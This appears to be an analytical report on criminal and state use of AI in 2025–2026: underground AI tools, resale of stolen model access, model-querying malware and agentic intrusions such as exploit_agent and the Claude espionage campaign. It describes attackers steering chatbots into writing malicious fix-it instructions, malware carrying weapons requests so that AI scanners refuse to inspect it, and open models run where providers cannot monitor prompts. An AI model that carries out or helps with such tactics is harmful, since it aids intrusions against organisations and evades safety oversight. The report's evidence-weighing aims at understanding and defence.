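GTIG concluded that the criminal market for AI tools had matured and that its products made attacks easier for less skilled criminals. Advertisements are better evidence for the first conclusion than for the second. They show that sellers saw a business opportunity and offered a wider range of products, but GTIG did not report testing the tools or measuring how buyers' attacks changed. In February 2026, GTIG mentioned an advertised tool, AutoGPT, that supposedly created and maintained autonomous agents,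 but said it had no evidence of anyone using such capabilities in real attacks. It also wrote that financially motivated hackers had not yet made breakthroughs in developing AI tools.

The evidence that criminals used ordinary AI products is firmer. COINBAIT, a phishing kit that GTIG identified in November 2025, imitated a large cryptocurrency exchange to steal login details. Its developers probably built it with Lovable, a commercial service that creates websites from written descriptions. The kit loaded images from Lovable's own site and contained wordy log messages like those language models often write. In another campaign, criminals got chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to produce fake instructions for fixing a computer that included a malicious command. They shared links to these chats and bought advertisements to attract readers. Anyone who followed the instructions installed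 malware. The criminals gained convincing text and a page on a website that people trust.

### Xanthorox and the move to underground models

GTIG found that the developers of Xanthorox, an underground AI tool, had connected several open-source programs to commercial AI products, including Gemini. The sellers advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could generate malware, ransomware and phishing content. Its reliance on commercial products complicates Billy Leonard's statement that guardrails were driving many adversaries to underground models.

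A criminal who gave up on Gemini and paid for Xanthorox might therefore still have been using Gemini through a middleman. Leonard could still be right about where criminals buy AI tools, but not necessarily about which models those tools use. GTIG thought hackers in general struggled to develop their own models and relied on mature ones. If so, the protections on commercial models matter even for underground products, and the companies that run those models can cut the products off. Google disabled all the Xanthorox accounts and projects it had identified.

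Evidence from one product cannot show how the rest of the market works, and some hackers have moved their AI use to where Google cannot see it. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE, September 2026) reported that GTIG had seen suspected activity by UNC6508, an alleged Chinese group, running open models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This kept its prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial models. Malware such as PROMPTSTEAL had already used an open model, though through a hosting service. However, a GTIG review in May 2026 found that both state-backed hackers and criminals were still using commercial models and working hard to get more access to them.

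### The trade in stolen access

By late 2026, much of the underground trade was in access to ordinary commercial models. Sellers only need to obtain accounts or API keys that somebody else pays for, and don't have to develop anything themselves. Sophos researchers saw forum users offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through brokers. Two of the sellers were new to the forums, but their posts quickly attracted interest and endorsements.

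Sellers get AI access in several ways. GTIG described attackers who exploited known weaknesses in open-source AI tools to steal users' keys. Mitchell reported that some infostealers, programs that collect passwords and similar data from infected computers, now also search the settings files of AI coding assistants, which can contain unencrypted keys. According to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*, some sellers instead collect free sign-up bonuses and credits meant for start-ups, then resell the access for a fraction of the official price.

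*黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese news article about a Financial Times interview with GTIG's John Hultquist, says sellers offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at up to 97% off. Some promised a free replacement account if the AI company banned the first one. Gizmodo reports that the security company Okta found sellers on Telegram advertising round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees.

Mitchell, citing GTIG's September 2026 update, reports that average underground prices for AI credentials had nevertheless more than doubled that year, with demand rising sharply for Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Even after doubling in price, a stolen account can still cost far less than a legitimate one. Mitchell does not give the prices or the number of sales. The increase suggests that buyers valued access more, but it may partly reflect sellers offering more expensive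 kinds of account.

The victims' bills are easier to measure. Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking, from "large language model". Kirk's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill in April for usage he had not authorised, and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost of the attacks it covers at hundreds of thousands of dollars in cloud bills. Mitchell describes an attacker who entered a company's cloud through an exposed GitHub token, switched on its AI services, started new servers and requested a larger allowance of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models.

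Hultquist argued that this gives attackers an economic advantage, since they get computing power cheaply while defenders pay full price. The trade is a poor measure of how much hacking is done with AI, because some buyers may only want a cheap subscription. GTIG noted that two of the platforms from which attackers steal keys are popular with people in countries that restrict access to AI services.

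## Had the threat entered a new phase?

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) announced a new phase in November 2025, referring to malware that queries a language model while it runs. A year later, there was little evidence that such malware had made attacks more effective. There was much better evidence for a different change. Attackers had started using agentic tools, in which a model plans and carries out many steps of an attack with little human direction.

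### What Google claimed in November 2025

GTIG's wording can be read as claiming only that hackers had used malware that queries an AI model in a real attack, for the first time GTIG knew of. PROMPTSTEAL's use against Ukraine is good evidence for that. The wording can also be read more broadly, to mean that hackers in general were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains". GTIG itself gave a reason to doubt this when it wrote, "We are only now starting to see this type of activity".

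Joyce's newsletter described hackers as experimenting with AI malware, then immediately described them as "shifting from experimentation to wider takeup of tools". The second description may fit hackers' everyday use of chatbots, but it doesn't fit PROMPTFLUX, which GTIG still classed as experimental. Google's summary post is also inconsistent. It first mentions experiments, but then lists malware that can "change its code on the fly" among the things GTIG had seen attackers using, although PROMPTFLUX's author had switched that function off.

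GTIG's staff were more careful when they talked to reporters. John Hultquist fairly described the malware as "a step forward from hypothetical", and later evidence can test the prediction that it would soon be "simply practical". Billy Leonard told Axios, "This isn't 'the sky is falling, end of the world'", and pointed out that hackers and defenders were adopting the same technology.

### The critics' case

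The critics' best argument was that a new technique matters little if attackers don't need it. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, told O'Flaherty that the discoveries were "pretty minor" and that criminals could still put huge companies out of action for months by phoning a service desk and asking for a password reset. Incident responders had likewise told Axios that most attackers relied on phishing and stolen credentials. David Sancho of Trend Micro also expected revoked keys to keep undermining the technique.

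Martin Kraemer of KnowBe4 expected PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT to have "limited to no impact" on defenders. He was right about PROMPTLOCK but seems to have underestimated QUIETVAULT, given the cloud breach that followed, even if AI contributed little to the breach.

Some of the criticism was misdirected. Ars Technica's headline called the five families "AI-developed", but GTIG's claim was about what the malware did when it ran, regardless of who had written it. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout drew this distinction correctly, telling O'Flaherty that these were not the first examples of AI-enabled malware but, on the evidence so far, the first to show AI working inside an attack.

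Gee's argument is compatible with GTIG's modest claim, because hackers can start doing something new long before it becomes the main problem for most organisations. But the critics have a strong case against the bold claim. GTIG had one confirmed state operation and one criminal campaign in which malware queried a model, and in both cases the model did not clearly do anything a programmer couldn't have done in advance.

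### Unit 42's count

Unit 42's August 2026 study seems to strengthen that case. It found only 12 of 405 AI-related samples on customers' computers. Unit 42 concluded that the rest were overwhelmingly demonstrations, security tests and researchers' uploads. Many attacked only the machine they ran on or private network addresses, and many kept detailed logs that a criminal would have switched off. Companies had submitted others to check their defences. Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer.

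The study gives good reason not to judge the threat by the number of files on VirusTotal. But it is a poor test of GTIG's claim, mainly because its data from customers' computers, which runs from December 2024 to June 2025, ends just as the malware in GTIG's report begins to appear. GTIG identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025, and attackers released QUIETVAULT that August.

Most of the 12 samples are also a different kind of malware. Eight of the files Unit 42 lists are versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think its developer wrote partly with AI, though the study's text gives the number as seven. Another file posed as a recipe-finding app and turned up at more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 included one sample only because it arrived alongside AI-branded bait, and under its inclusion rule a cryptocurrency miner could qualify by having "ChatGPT" in its filename.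 None of GTIG's five families is among the 12 samples, and Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the samples as querying a model. The 3% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often model-querying malware reaches victims.

Unit 42 wrote that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". This is true of FunkSec but not of PROMPTSTEAL. Unit 42 searched for the exact digital fingerprints of known files. Any change to a file gives it a new fingerprint, so if malware did rewrite itself, this search would miss the new versions. Palo Alto Networks sells the products whose success the study reports.

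Later malware only partly supports Hultquist's prediction. PROMPTSPY used Gemini for a task that is hard to script, but HONESTCUE was probably still a proof of concept when GTIG described it in February 2026. In September, SiliconANGLE reported that a criminal group called TeamPCP had put extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons into some of its malware, probably so that AI security scanners would refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code below. This tactic resembles FRUITSHELL's, and the malware doesn't need to query a model to use it.

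Unit 42's leaders described a much more serious threat from agents than the study found from malware. CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* quotes Sam Rubin, who runs the group, calling the change "a generational shift in cybersecurity". Rubin gave the example of an attack on a customer in which the intruder used an agentic framework to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses in less than 10 hours, which Rubin estimated would previously have taken at least 10 days. The estimate is rough, covers one case and comes from a company that sells defences. It doesn't contradict the study, because AI malware could be mostly demonstration code while attackers used agents to break in with ordinary tools.

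### From malware to agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an attack of this kind in the same month as GTIG's report. Chinese hackers had used Claude to run most of an espionage campaign. According to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, agents performed 80–90% of the operations independently. They identified valuable targets, discovered and exploited vulnerabilities, and gathered credentials. People intervened fewer than seven times, at critical decision points. The percentage may exaggerate the model's independence, since a few decisions about whom to attack and what to take can matter more than thousands of routine steps. Even so, Claude had far more to decide than Qwen did in PROMPTSTEAL.

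GTIG's own reports moved from malware to agents over the following year.

| GTIG report | Overall judgement | Main new case | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | "A new operational phase of AI abuse" | PROMPTSTEAL | Wrote commands for malware |
| February 2026 | No breakthroughs by state-backed or influence groups | HONESTCUE | Wrote code for malware |
| May 2026 | "Industrial-scale application of generative models" | A criminal exploit for an unknown flaw | Helped to develop the exploit |
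| September 2026 | Agents needed less direction, but attacks were not fully autonomous | Mass theft of credentials | Ran the scanning and theft |
| November 2026 | "A significant threshold" | exploit_agent | Found flaws, then wrote and ran exploits |

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) wrote that hackers were "beginning to show interest" in AI agents. The Chinese group APT31 had tried Hexstrike, a set of tools for AI-assisted security testing, and another Chinese group, UNC795, had used Gemini to build a tool for auditing code. GTIG judged that no state-backed group had fundamentally changed the threat, three months after Anthropic reported the Claude campaign. GTIG may not have considered that campaign a breakthrough, or it may have been describing only what it had seen itself.

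By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a transition from "nascent" AI operations to industrial-scale use. Its tone had changed a lot in three months, and the transition it described was in hackers' use of AI in general rather than in malware that queries a model.

In the most striking case in May, criminals with a record of mass attacks had developed an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a widely used open-source tool for administering computer systems. The exploit used a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed, and let them bypass two-factor authentication. Insurance Business' *Google warns* lists the signs that a model had written the exploit script: a great many explanatory comments, a textbook-like structure and an invented severity score.

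These signs are good evidence about who wrote the exploit but weaker evidence about who found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. But the type of flaw makes it more plausible that AI found it. The Next Web describes it as a logic error in code that looked correct to traditional scanners, and a model that can follow what code is meant to do might notice such an error. GTIG did not think the criminals had used Gemini. It worked with the software's maker and, by its account, prevented the mass attack. One foiled attack is not enough to support The Next Web's conclusion that criminals were using AI to find such flaws "at scale".

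### The attacks of late 2026

The credential theft that GTIG reported in September succeeded. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud system, then gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions for its agents. The agents scanned other systems for weaknesses, fixed errors and switched between network addresses without an operator. In less than six hours, the attacker planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of third-party credentials. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

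CyberInsider reports that GTIG's researchers considered the attack significant for its speed and independence, since the hacking techniques were not new. GTIG also found an exposed server running an agentic platform called "Recon", which had organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets. But a Chinese espionage group that tried to build an agent to explore targets by itself did not get past the design stage.

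Hultquist's public comments had also moved on from malware. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes Hultquist saying in September that all threat actors were probably using AI "in some capacity" and had benefited from it. This is an assumption, and it covers anything from translating an email to automating an attack. Hultquist was more specific about future attacks, predicting that criminals would "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

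On 30 October, GTIG and Mandiant published advice on defending against ARTEX and similar frameworks. These are tools for penetration testing, in which security staff look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with its owner's permission. GTIG's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) refers to "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". This judgement is about agents, so it doesn't contradict GTIG's February view that AI malware had brought no paradigm shift.

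Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) went further on 16 November, in a report titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Its main evidence was a system it named exploit_agent, which it had found on an exposed server. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update to find what the update had fixed, and therefore how to attack anyone who hadn't installed it. It then wrote an exploit and ran it automatically. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that victims' data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. GTIG did not name a group, but it inferred that the hackers spoke Russian, based on comments in the code that included an instruction on where to enter API keys.

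Otto describes an attack run by AI from end to end, but in the words Otto quotes, GTIG claims only that hackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and installing web shells, but that doesn't prove an agent ran them. Someone also had to set up the system and supply its keys. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, adds that GTIG's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement in the same article that hackers were building attacks "all without human involvement", so the safest reading is that nobody had to approve each exploit.

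Comparing November with September is similarly difficult. According to CyberInsider's account of the September report, GTIG had not seen hackers automate the whole process of finding and exploiting zero-days. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, says more broadly that GTIG had reported no fully autonomous attacks in September, and that this had changed by November. But exploit_agent attacked flaws that already had a published fix, which is easier because the fix shows where to look. GTIG thinks attackers may prefer these flaws for that reason.

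It is also unclear how well exploit_agent worked. GTIG's Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that the hackers had automated the process of gaining unauthorised access to organisations (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026). Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said more cautiously that it led to "an attempted break-in". The stolen data on the server supports Vanderlee's account, but it doesn't establish how many of the break-ins were automated.

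Attacks on PaperCut, a print-management program, better show the possible scale. Hackers began exploiting two previously unknown flaws in it in late August. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, according to Riley, a campaign began hitting hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits built using models. In one case, the attackers gained administrator control of a network within minutes.

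Other evidence from the autumn is more mixed. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of a fix for two flaws in the programming language PHP, but most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. However, the count doesn't show how many of these flaws attackers had found with AI. AI agents running freely also leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect for now.

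### Does speed count as a new phase?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed that attacks were increasing and that the methods were old. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers could find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a far larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts at the time had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws vendors were uncovering.

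Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving agentic frameworks, most prominently ARTEX. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to the availability of these frameworks together with cheap open models and illegal resellers of model access. It added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. The NCSC's account is valuable support for GTIG because the agency doesn't sell security products, though it didn't publish a count of the attacks.

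In November 2026, Hultquist similarly said that the attacks used no "groundbreaking methods" and exploited unfixed problems "with much greater speed and scale", according to Mancini. By the standard GTIG had used since January 2025, even exploit_agent might count as a productivity gain rather than a novel capability.

That standard is too narrow for these attacks. An organisation that takes a week to install security updates may have been reasonably safe when attackers needed longer than that to build an exploit. If they need only a day, the organisation is exposed for most of the week, even though the attack contains nothing new. Costello told Information Age that a patch "only protects you once you've installed it", and that AI had shortened the time available to install it. This changes the threat for defenders, and it supports the idea of a new phase better than any of the malware GTIG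 described in 2025. Gee's advice to get the basics right still holds, because prompt updates and careful control of credentials would stop many of these attacks.

Attackers may not yet be using the most capable models in this way. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC was responding to a test in which two AI models completed the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, with no planted flaw to help them. This was evidence of what models could do in a test, but the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported in November came largely from cheap models and freely available tools.
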